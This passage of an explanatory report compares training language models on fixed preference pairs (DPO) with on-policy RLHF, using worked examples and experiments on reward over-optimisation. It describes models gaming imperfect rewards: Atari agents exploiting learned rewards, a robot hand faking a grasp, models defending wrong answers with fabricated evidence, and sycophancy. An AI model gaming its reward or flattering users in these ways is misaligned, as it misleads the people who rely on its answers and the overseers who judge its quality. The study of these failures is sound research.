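# Fixed preference data and on-policy training under imperfect rewards: which is safer against reward hacking

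## What is fixed and what is fresh in preference training

Preference training is a late stage in building a chatbot. A language model that has learned to predict text can write fluently, but its answers may still be unhelpful, false or harmful. Developers therefore collect comparisons, in which a person or another model picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and train the language model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first train a separate reward model on the comparisons to score answers, then train the language model to produce answers that score well.

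The score is an imperfect stand-in for quality. Training can raise it without improving the answers, or while making them worse, which researchers call reward hacking. For instance, if a reward model slightly overrates long answers, training against it can make a concise model wordy.

Researchers disagree about how to limit reward hacking. Some argue that training on a fixed set of comparisons is safer because the model then never searches for answers that fool the score. Others argue that only the model's own current answers show where the model and its reward are wrong. Some of this disagreement is about evidence, but much of it arises because papers use "offline" and "online" for different arrangements.

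### From comparisons to a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human judgements on answers from many language models. A user asked who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised the user to check a recent source, and the rater preferred GPT-4's answer. The record consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. It contains no score and does not show whether the rater preferred the answer for its accuracy, caution or length.

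To get from choices to scores, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$, and $r(x,y)$ is the unobserved reward of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns a difference in reward into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding ten points to every answer's reward would leave these probabilities unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of the reward.

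Developers fit a reward model $r_\phi$, with adjustable parameters $\phi$, by minimising

$$-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of pairs and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average. In practice they usually take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with one that yields a single number. The result assigns a number to any text whatever, including text that resembles nothing in $\mathcal{D}$.

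The model in training is the policy, $\pi(y\mid x)$: a probability distribution over answers to each prompt. Its starting point, the model before preference training, is the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Standard RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

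The first term is the average score of the policy's own answers. The second penalizes the KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence, which is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over answers drawn from the policy. The divergence is zero when $\pi$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ agree and grows as the policy moves away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The KL weight $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

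This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, made the basis of a new method:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The best policy is the reference policy with each answer's probability multiplied by an exponential of its reward. An answer that the reference policy gives 1% of the time can therefore become common if the reward overrates it by a few points. The penalty depends only on how far the policy moves from the reference policy, so it is the same for a move towards better answers as for an equally large move towards an exploit (an output that the reward overrates).

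Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula round. If each reward implies an optimal policy, each policy also implies a reward, namely $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one subtracts the reward of one answer from the reward of another. Putting what remains into the Bradley-Terry model gives the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO):

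$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w)-s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big],\qquad s_\theta(x,y)=\beta\,\big(\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters and $s_\theta$ is the part of the policy's implied reward that survives the subtraction. Each training step raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and the step is larger when the policy currently ranks the pair the wrong way round. Nobody needs to fit a separate reward model or draw a single answer from the policy. The method still has a reward, though. It sits inside the policy, and whatever is wrong with the comparisons goes straight into it.

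### Three regimes under two names

Training on fixed pairs is the simplest arrangement. Someone collects the comparisons, and the developer runs DPO or a similar method on them until the loss is low enough. In the original DPO recipe, the answers come from the reference policy, but developers often reuse public datasets whose answers came from other models. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* that the data may then differ from the policy's answers at the start, and that the policy drifts further from the data as it trains.

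Standard RLHF trains against a frozen reward. The developer fits a reward model to the preference pairs once. The policy then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation, which limits the size of each update) shifts the policy towards the high scorers. Iterative DPO works similarly. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) describes how the current policy generates several answers to a prompt, a fitted preference model picks the best and the worst, and DPO trains on that new pair. Both methods use new answers, but all their information about human preferences still comes from the original pairs.

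Papers often call this "online" training. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) state that the reward for their online method comes from the same dataset their offline method uses, and that this is why the online method's advantage is not obvious. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such as learning to play a game, the environment supplies the true reward for each new action, whereas here a model estimates it.

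Zhang and colleagues point out that processing data cannot add information to it (the data processing inequality), so a preference model that knows only the original pairs cannot learn more about people by labelling new answers. Yet iterative DPO still beat ordinary DPO when they trained both from the same dataset, with a larger reward model standing in for the human. They attribute part of the gain to the separate preference model, which judged newly generated answers more accurately than the DPO policy's implicit reward did. The same comparisons can apparently produce more or less accurate judgments of unseen answers, depending on the model fitted to them.

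Training with fresh labels uses new judgements of the policy's current answers. Guo and colleagues use a language model as the judge. At each step, their algorithm draws a prompt, samples two answers from the current policy, has the judge pick the better one, and updates the policy on that pair with the DPO loss or a similar loss. The judge scores the pair in both orders and the algorithm averages the results, because the order can affect the judgement. Human labels at every step would cost far too much, so most fresh labels in the literature come from models.

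The distinction between a frozen reward and fresh labels is not sharp. In their table of methods, Guo and colleagues list iterative DPO as using "online feedback", but in the caption they warn that a reward model trained on pre-collected pairs cannot get feedback on the policy's responses. Their alternative has a related weakness, because its judge is also a model that does not change during training. Its labels are new, but if it overrates some kind of answer, it will do so at every step. The judge adds little unless it has knowledge that the original pairs lack.

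*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) reports a small comparison of labellers for on-policy answers, using online DPO to train a 3-billion-parameter policy. A fine-tuned half-billion-parameter "weak teacher" gave substantially worse results than a dedicated reward model of about the same size. Both labelled the policy's current answers, so the difference came from label quality.

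The finding "online beats offline" can therefore mean two different things. If the online arm used a frozen reward learned from the same pairs as the offline arm, the experiment tests how sampling and scoring use the same information. If the online arm used fresh labels from a better judge, it also had more information, and the result may have little to do with sampling.

### Errors from thin data and errors from the labeller

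A reward model can be wrong because its data is sparse. Any dataset of preference pairs covers a tiny fraction of the answers a language model could give, and the reward model extrapolates to the rest. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu et al., 2024) gives this as one of two standard explanations of reward hacking. The policy keeps producing answers unlike the training data, some of them get undeserved high scores, and training reinforces those. The other explanation is that the reward is mis-specified even where there is data, because the reward model has learned to reward a feature that only correlates with quality.

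Labelling the relevant answers reduces extrapolation errors, but it doesn't correct the labellers' own errors. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) gathers evidence that human judgements track output length and that annotators systematically reward sycophancy, meaning answers that flatter the user or endorse what the user already believes. Collecting more labels from the same people gives a more precise estimate of their preferences, including these biases.

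*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses what a reward model with unlimited comparisons and unlimited capacity learns about prompts in which the user is mistaken. It proves that if the Bradley-Terry form fits the population's preferences, the reward favours agreement over correction exactly when the raters do, on average over pairs that contain one answer of each kind. Because the average is over log-odds, raters can prefer agreement in most pairs and still produce a reward that favours correction, if they prefer the correction very strongly in a few pairs.

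They also work out what training then does. Let $g(x,y)$ be 1 if an answer shows some bad behaviour and 0 otherwise. In the notation used above, the optimal policy's rate of that behaviour differs from the reference policy's rate by

$$\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(g(x,y),\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big)$$

where Cov is the covariance, positive when the bad answers tend to carry the larger exponential weights. At a low $\beta$ those weights depend heavily on the extreme scores, so a few bad answers with very high rewards can outweigh a reward model that is right on average. And if the reference policy almost never agrees with a given falsehood, there is little for training to amplify.

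To find out how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues added a user's wrong opinion to factual questions and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. Because the study tested finished reward models, it cannot distinguish the raters' preferences from errors in fitting the models to those preferences.

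*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) isolated superficial features of answers and compared models' choices with people's. The models conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. The features correlated positively with the models' preferences (+0.36) and slightly negatively with people's (−0.12), so the models favoured features that people, if anything, disliked. In principle, the right comparisons could correct this, since the labellers do not share the error.

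Small labeller biases can have large effects on the trained model. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues, from results in supervised learning, that neural networks often tolerate random label noise but absorb errors that point in a consistent direction. It gives the example of a bias that raises the chance of preferring one of two equally good answers from 50% to 53%, which is a reward gap of 0.12 under the Bradley-Terry model. At a KL weight of 0.1, which Guo and colleagues used for DPO, the closed-form optimum multiplies the odds between the two answers by $e^{1.2}$, or about 3.3. Since DPO aims at the same optimum as RLHF, a fixed dataset does not prevent this amplification.

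The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accordingly lists separate remedies for these problems. It recommends length-controlled evaluation when raters favor long answers, fact-checking and expert labels when they trust fluent wrong answers, and further rounds of data collection when the policy has begun to produce unusual outputs. Fresh labels should help with the unusual outputs, but they should help with the other two problems only if they come from better judges than the original raters.

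### What "safer" can mean

One meaning of "safer" is higher true quality at equal KL divergence from the reference policy. Tang and colleagues compare methods this way because true quality typically rises and then falls as training on a flawed reward moves the policy further from the reference, a decline known as over-optimisation. If the methods were not compared at equal divergence, one could look safe merely because its training stopped early. Such studies usually measure "true" quality with a stronger model that stands in for human judges.

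A policy with high average quality can still produce rare but very harmful outputs, so a developer may care more about how often outputs are harmful and how harmful they are. Shapira and colleagues define sycophancy as the probability that the policy agrees with the user when the user is wrong. A rate like this does not measure severity, so agreeing with a wrong date counts the same as agreeing with a wrong dose of medicine. A small KL divergence also does not guarantee a low rate of harm, because a policy can stay close to its reference on nearly every answer and concentrate its divergence on one bad answer.

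Reward hacking can also go unnoticed. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), one baseline trained Claude Haiku 4.5 against scores from the same model acting as a proxy judge. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, evaluated the policy every 50 to 100 training steps. The experimenters stopped training once the stronger model's score began to fall, and kept the previous checkpoint. The proxy's scores could not have shown when to stop, because training was optimising them.

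A human check would also miss some failures. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a finding that RLHF-trained models learned to defend incorrect answers with fabricated or cherry-picked evidence. Human approval rose, but correctness barely changed. On-policy training at least keeps producing answers from the current model that someone can inspect. DPO does not do this on its own, although a developer can draw samples between training steps to look for problems.

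### Three answers, worked through

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. A is good, B is mediocre, and C is harmful. Their true rewards are 1, 0 and −5, and the reference policy gives them with probabilities 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, so its expected true reward is 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55. The dataset compares only A with B, and the raters judge that pair accurately, preferring A 73% of the time. A reward model fitted to these comparisons correctly scores A at 1 and B at 0, but the data don't constrain its score for C, which happens to be 4. The KL weight is 1.

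With the reward frozen, the closed-form solution multiplies each reference probability by the exponential of its score. A gets 0.60 × $e$ = 1.63, B stays at 0.39, and C gets 0.01 × $e^4$ = 0.55. After dividing each value by their sum, C's probability is 21%, up from 1% under the reference. The average score under the reward model rises from 0.64 to 1.49, while the average true reward falls from 0.55 to −0.43.

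DPO on the fixed pairs raises the odds of A against B to about 4.2 to 1. Suppose the policy has a separate logit for each answer, an adjustable number that it exponentiates and normalises to get a probability. Training then raises A's logit by 0.5, lowers B's by 0.5 and leaves C's unchanged. C ends with a probability of 0.8%, and the true reward is 0.76. With fresh labels, once the policy has sampled C and a judge has rated it correctly, C's probability falls almost to zero and the true reward is 0.81.

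| Training | A | B | C | KL divergence | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 60.0% | 39.0% | 1.0% | 0 | 0.55 |
| Fixed pairs, C's logit unchanged | 80.0% | 19.1% | 0.8% | 0.09 | 0.76 |
| Frozen reward | 63.5% | 15.2% | 21.3% | 0.54 | −0.43 |
| Fresh labels, C rated correctly | 80.7% | 19.3% | 0.003% | 0.10 | 0.81 |

The frozen reward moved the policy much further than the other methods, which accounts for part of the harm. Raising its KL weight to about 1.7 lowers the divergence to 0.10, the same as with fresh labels. C then has a probability of 6.6% and the true reward is 0.36, which is still worse than with no training.

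The good result for fixed pairs depends on the assumption about C's logit. A real language model has no separate logit for each answer. Its parameters are shared, so a step that changes A and B may change C as well. The DPO loss does not depend on C's probability, so any policy with odds of 4.2 to 1 between A and B has the same loss, including one that gives C a probability of 90% and has a true reward of −4.42. Rafailov and colleagues show in their 2024 paper that this is true in general, and *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) gives a similar three-answer case.

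Fresh labels help only if C appears in the samples. A hundred samples from the reference policy have a 63% chance of including it. Once a flawed reward has pushed C to 21%, just ten samples have a 91% chance of including it. On-policy training makes an exploit easier to find by making it more common. This is reassuring if the judge recognises C as an exploit and the policy is not yet in use.

If the judge also gives C a 4, the fresh labels reproduce the frozen-reward result exactly, with 21% on C and a true reward of −0.43. Bias in the original raters does harm even where data is plentiful. Suppose they overrate B by two points, perhaps because it is longer, and so prefer it to A 73% of the time. Fixed pairs then give a true reward of 0.31, and fresh labels from the same raters give 0.36 even if they rate C correctly. The frozen reward, which also misjudges C, gives −0.22. All three are below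 the untrained model's 0.55, and more comparisons of A with B by the same raters would not change that.

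## 2017 to 2022: reward models trained once and then optimised against

In the three-answer example, the frozen reward did the most damage because nobody had compared the harmful answer with anything. Researchers encountered this problem in video games before language models. Games suit such experiments because an experimenter can hide the score from the agent (the game-playing policy), train the agent on preferences, and then use the score to check what it learned.

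### Atari agents and early feedback

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. An annotator watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the one in which better things happened. A reward model learned to predict those choices while the agent learned to collect the predicted reward. Annotation continued during training, so the annotator kept seeing recent play. In the Atari games, 500 comparisons used clips from an untrained agent, and about 5,000 more were made during training, at a declining rate.

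*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) tested which parts of its method mattered by removing them one at a time. One variant gathered all its comparisons at the start of training and performed poorly, despite having nearly as many labels as the full method. In Pong, where a player scores by knocking the ball past the opponent's paddle, this variant sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not score any, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events.

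Christiano and colleagues attribute this to the agent visiting different states as it learns. The reward model had learned only from early play, so it captured only part of the true reward, and maximising that part produced behaviour that was bad under the true reward. In Pong, an untrained agent presumably misses the ball constantly and rarely wins a point, so early clips would contain plenty of evidence that missing is bad and little that scoring is good. The paper concludes that human feedback must be "intertwined with RL learning rather than provided statically".

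The synthetic labels in this ablation came from a program that compared clips by the game's own score, so biased judgement cannot explain the failure. Limited data is the likely cause. The experiment was small, though, with each Atari curve averaging three runs, and the odd Pong behaviour appeared only some of the time.

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) ran a rough test of whether developers could avoid reward hacking by waiting until the agent played well before freezing the reward model. Their agents, tested on nine games, first imitated a human player and then trained on up to 6,800 comparisons. They updated the reward model on new labels every 100,000 agent steps, for 500 rounds. After a successful run, they froze the finished reward model and trained a new agent against it from scratch.

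A finished reward model did not do significantly better in any game than one that was still updating, even though it should have made learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse, with the predicted reward rising dramatically while the game score collapsed. Ibarz and colleagues found that learned rewards generally matched the true score well over 1,000 steps but more coarsely over 25, and they suggest that agents exploited rewards credited at slightly the wrong moment. Even labels collected throughout one agent's progress to good play therefore did not make the reward safe for another agent to optimise.

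Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when they froze the feedback. Exploits also appeared while the reward model was updating, but they did not last. The game score would dip while the predicted reward rose, especially with noisy labels, and then the score would recover. Once an exploit became common in the agent's play, it also became common in the clips that annotators labelled.

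Most of those runs also used synthetic labels. With human annotators, some agents learned the wrong behaviour even though the labels were current, and more labels from the same people would not have corrected this. In Montezuma's Revenge, annotators penalised deaths, which the game does not, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes do better by dropping the ball to get an easy hit on the restart.

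### Slower refreshes for language models

Language models changed the setting because a pretrained model already writes fluent text, so it can serve as a reference policy worth staying close to. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used a KL penalty to keep a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 close to its pretrained state, partly to keep the policy in the range where the reward model's scores were still valid.

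Ziegler and colleagues also compared two ways of collecting labels. Offline, labellers judged only the original model's answers. Online, they also judged the current policy's answers, and the reward model was retrained 19 times as the policy learned. On two tasks about style, such as continuing a story in a cheerful tone, 5,000 labels worked equally well either way. On summarisation with 60,000 labels, human judges preferred the online model's summaries 64% of the time for Reddit posts and 65% for news articles. (The paper's introduction puts the Reddit figure at 71%.) The offline model's summaries were often inaccurate. The researchers could not afford to repeat runs with human labels, and they warn that a similar gap in automatic scores might be largely noise.

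The online summariser copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news, yet labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% and 84% of cases respectively. Copying is an easy way to be accurate and is quick to check, so labellers who mainly looked for copying could work fast. The researchers noticed too late, partly because continuous collection made label quality hard to monitor. Whether this counts as reward hacking is debatable. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, 26 of the online model's were accurate on Reddit and 29 on news, against 6 on each for the untuned model. But the labellers wanted a different kind of summary from the one the researchers had in mind, and refreshing the labels only reinforced their preference.

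In the same project, a bug flipped the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty, so training reinforced the text that low ratings were meant to discourage. Labellers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model quickly learned to write nothing else while the researchers were asleep. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that any labeller should be able to halt a training run.

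After this experience they recommended collecting labels in batches. The developer trains a reward model, freezes it while the policy trains, gathers labels on the new policy's answers, and repeats. This simplifies the software and leaves time to check the labellers' work. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used this approach in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* for models of up to 6.7 billion parameters, alternating between collecting large batches of comparisons and retraining on all the labels so far. They call this "the offline setting", although the batches included answers from the current policy. In this report's terms, it is a frozen reward with an occasional refresh.

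Stiennon and colleagues also trained their labellers closely and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Labellers then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%). The resulting models' summaries beat the human-written ones, but this does not show how often labels need refreshing, because the models were much larger than those of 2019, the labels were better, and the team changed its procedure along the way instead of following the loop exactly.

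In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic settled on a roughly weekly training cycle. Crowdworkers talked with the latest policies and chose between pairs of replies, and the team then updated both the reward model and the policy. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistants to those trained on the earlier "static" dataset. The weekly cycle also brought in more data, so the team ran another comparison with dataset size and other settings held fixed to rule out the extra data as the explanation.

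Bai and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to a better supply of very good answers. As a policy improves, its reward model has to tell good answers from excellent ones, and early models produce few excellent answers to learn from. The harmlessness data leaned towards bad behaviour, because crowdworkers tried to provoke it and picked the more harmful reply at each turn. Bai and colleagues think this explored bad behaviour thoroughly but was probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour. On-policy data therefore depends on where people steer the conversation as well as on which policy wrote the answers.

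A separate test used two reward models, each trained on half of the static dataset. A policy was optimised against one and scored with the other. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training gave higher scores than the held-out one, a sign that the policy was exploiting quirks of the training model. Larger reward models were more robust to this. The test probably understates the problem, since both halves came from the same pool of crowdworkers and any bias common to both would raise both scores.

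### A scaling law for over-optimisation

Bai and colleagues also found that reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence for much of training. The closed-form optimum from the previous section may explain this. If scores under the reference policy are normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, optimising with a KL weight $\beta$ raises the average score by $s^2/\beta$ at a divergence of $s^2/(2\beta^2)$, so the gain equals $s\sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. This gain is in the proxy reward; Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied how true quality changes over the same range of KL divergence.

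Answering that with people would have taken a huge number of labels, so Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project as the standard of truth. This "gold" model compared pairs of answers from the policy and always marked the one it scored higher as preferred. They used 90,000 of these comparisons to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters and kept another 10,000 as a test set. The policies were GPT-3 models already trained on human demonstrations. Gao and colleagues optimised them against a frozen proxy and tracked the gold score.

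They optimised with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, and with best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers from the unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The KL divergence of the best-of-$n$ distribution from the policy is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 5.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for $n = 1{,}000$ and about 10 nats for $n = 60{,}000$.

With $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, and the gold score $R$ set to zero for the initial policy, they fitted these curves:

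$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{bon}}-\beta_{\mathrm{bon}}\,d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}}-\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted coefficients, and $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL weight. Roughly, $\alpha$ gives the early rate of improvement and $\beta$ the strength of the later decline. With both methods, the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score peaks and then falls. For best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and returns to its starting level at $e$ times that distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

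Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-$n$ curve from data up to $n=1{,}000$, then used it to accurately predict the results up to $n=60{,}000$. The reinforcement learning curve is less reliable because its slope is infinite at zero, which cannot be right for very small changes to the policy.

Best-of-$n$ also shows that a flawed reward can be over-optimised without on-policy training, just by searching for high scores. Every answer comes from the original model, whose parameters don't change, yet the gold score still falls once $n$ is large enough. In one example, a 12-million-parameter proxy scored answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The proxy's highest-scoring answer out of 10 was "A sponge". Out of 100, it was a sentence about tornadoes, which the proxy scored much higher than "A sponge" and the gold model scored much lower.

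#### Effects of data, model size and the KL penalty

Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$ in both curves, and $\beta$ fell smoothly enough with size to be predictable. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ hardly depended on reward model size, so a larger reward model mainly delayed the decline and made it less steep.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size barely beat chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not improve the gold score, whereas training on 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially. All the comparisons were in place before optimisation began, so this is evidence that more data helps, not that fresher data does.

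A larger policy did not exploit the proxy more. The 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues had expected it to over-optimise sooner. They tested only two sizes, and they warn that none of their models could deliberately manipulate a reward model, as more capable systems might.

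Adding a KL penalty, as is standard practice, let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score at that divergence. In effect, the penalty acted like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

They also found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for a similar amount of optimisation. When they plotted gold score against proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. Equal KL divergence is therefore an imperfect basis for comparing methods, including in later comparisons of fixed and on-policy training.

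#### How much refreshing should help

Noise in the proxy would not by itself produce the decline. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. An answer that scores two points above average on the proxy is then, on average, one point above average in true reward. Selecting harder on the proxy therefore still improves the answers, though by only half as much as the proxy scores suggest. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the proxy extrapolating to answers unlike its training data.

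The fitted curve allows a rough estimate of how much fresh labels should help with such errors. Suppose a developer covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds and trains a new reward model before each one. If $\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}}$ and $\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}$ stay the same and distances add up across rounds, each round contributes $\frac{d}{k}\big(\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}}-\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\log\frac{d}{k}\big)$. The total is

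$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}}-\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\log d+\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\log k)$$

Refreshing therefore adds $\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\,d\log k$. The benefit grows with the distance the policy moves, and each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount. The formula also implies a peak $k$ times as far out and $k$ times as high, but Gao and colleagues expect the law to fail when the rounds become very short. They calculated the benefit of refreshing but did not test it, and they list experiments with several rounds as future work. The estimate also leaves $\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}}$ unchanged, so refreshing does not reduce losses from ordinary noise.

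The setup assumes that the labeller is right, which Gao and colleagues name as its main limitation. They recall a simulated robotic hand from the 2017 work that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. The gold model also makes mistakes. On the riddle about holes, it scored an answer about potholes highest among the selected answers, ahead of the correct answer, a sponge.

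### What these experiments did not compare

The comparisons of this period tested frozen reward models against ones that were updated as the policy changed. In both conditions, an algorithm generated new behaviour and reinforced whatever scored well. The frozen reward models usually did worse. The difference was clear in some of the games but less certain in summarisation, where the evidence came from a few expensive runs. These results are a good reason not to optimise hard against a frozen reward model, and work from 2025 and 2026 has returned to retraining reward models on the policy's outputs.

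None of these experiments trained a policy directly on fixed preference pairs. DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in May 2023, does this and draws no samples during training, so the Atari agents that exploited frozen rewards are not evidence about it. The 2022 scaling law was not evidence about DPO either until later researchers fitted the same curve to direct methods.

The closest equivalent to training directly on fixed data was a baseline in the 2018 Atari study whose agents only imitated recorded human play, so they had no learned reward to exploit. Agents that also learned from preferences beat them in at least seven of the nine games. In Private Eye, however, imitation was hard to beat, and preference feedback seriously hurt performance unless the reward model also learned to prefer the human recordings to the agent's early play. Unlike preference pairs, recordings of good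 play show an agent what to do, so the result does not carry over directly to DPO.

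## 2023 to 2024: training directly on preference pairs, and how it over-optimises

In 2024 experiments with DPO, the model's answers first improved and then got worse as training moved it away from the reference model. Researchers disagree about whether to call this reward hacking. Some researchers had concluded that DPO avoids reward hacking altogether because it does not train against a frozen reward model.

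### Why fixed pairs might protect a policy

DPO trains only on pairs of answers that a rater has already compared, so it never needs a score for an unfamiliar answer. An exploit outside the data gets no reward, and because DPO does not sample from the policy, training does not search for exploits. The pairs also exist before training starts, so a developer can read them and remove those that favour flattery or dangerous advice. In reinforcement learning, nobody can read in advance what the policy will write during training.

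There is good evidence that reward models judge unfamiliar answers badly. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, against a proxy reward model, and treated a larger reward model's judgments as correct. They split the policy's answers into those made only of tokens that the preference data supports and those with at least one token that almost never occurs there in the same context. When comparing supported answers, the proxy agreed with the larger model on which was better 72 to 76% of the time, depending on the run. For unsupported answers, agreement was only 58 to 62%, where chance would give 50%, and these answers became more common as training went on.

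Dai and colleagues conclude that this problem does not arise in DPO because it has no reward model. They say DPO can overfit, fitting its training pairs so closely that it does worse on other prompts, but they treat that as a different problem. In their comparison, DPO's answers beat PPO's 62% of the time.

That figure probably makes DPO look better than it is, because the standard PPO that Dai and colleagues used had no KL penalty and over-optimised severely. In the same comparison, their own version of PPO beat DPO about 74% of the time. It gives the lowest possible value to tokens the preference data does not support, which keeps it near the data while still letting it explore. They attribute the result to DPO's inability to try new answers and its dependence on the quality of its dataset. Exploration therefore seems to have helped when training stayed near the data, although it did harm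 in the unrestrained standard PPO.

Soon after DPO appeared, one AI safety researcher questioned the protection argument. DPO's loss comes from the same KL-penalised objective as RLHF, so the researcher expected the trained policy to have similar incentives. The researcher suspected, without much confidence, that reward hacking had moved from an explicit reward to an implicit one, and suggested testing this with an experiment like the 2022 scaling-law study by Gao and colleagues.

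### The rise and fall of the win rate

Rafailov and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind in 2024. They tested DPO and two relatives, IPO (identity preference optimisation) and SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration). All three look at the margin $m$ by which the policy's implicit reward favours the preferred answer over the rejected one:

$$m=s_\theta(x,y_w)-s_\theta(x,y_l)$$

They differ in how they penalise it:

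$$\text{DPO: } -\log\sigma(m)\qquad \text{IPO: } (m-1)^2\qquad \text{SLiC: } \max(0,\,1-m)$$

DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so every pair keeps pushing the policy to widen it. SLiC's loss stops pushing once the margin reaches 1. IPO's loss also aims for a margin of 1, but it pushes the margin back down if it goes higher.

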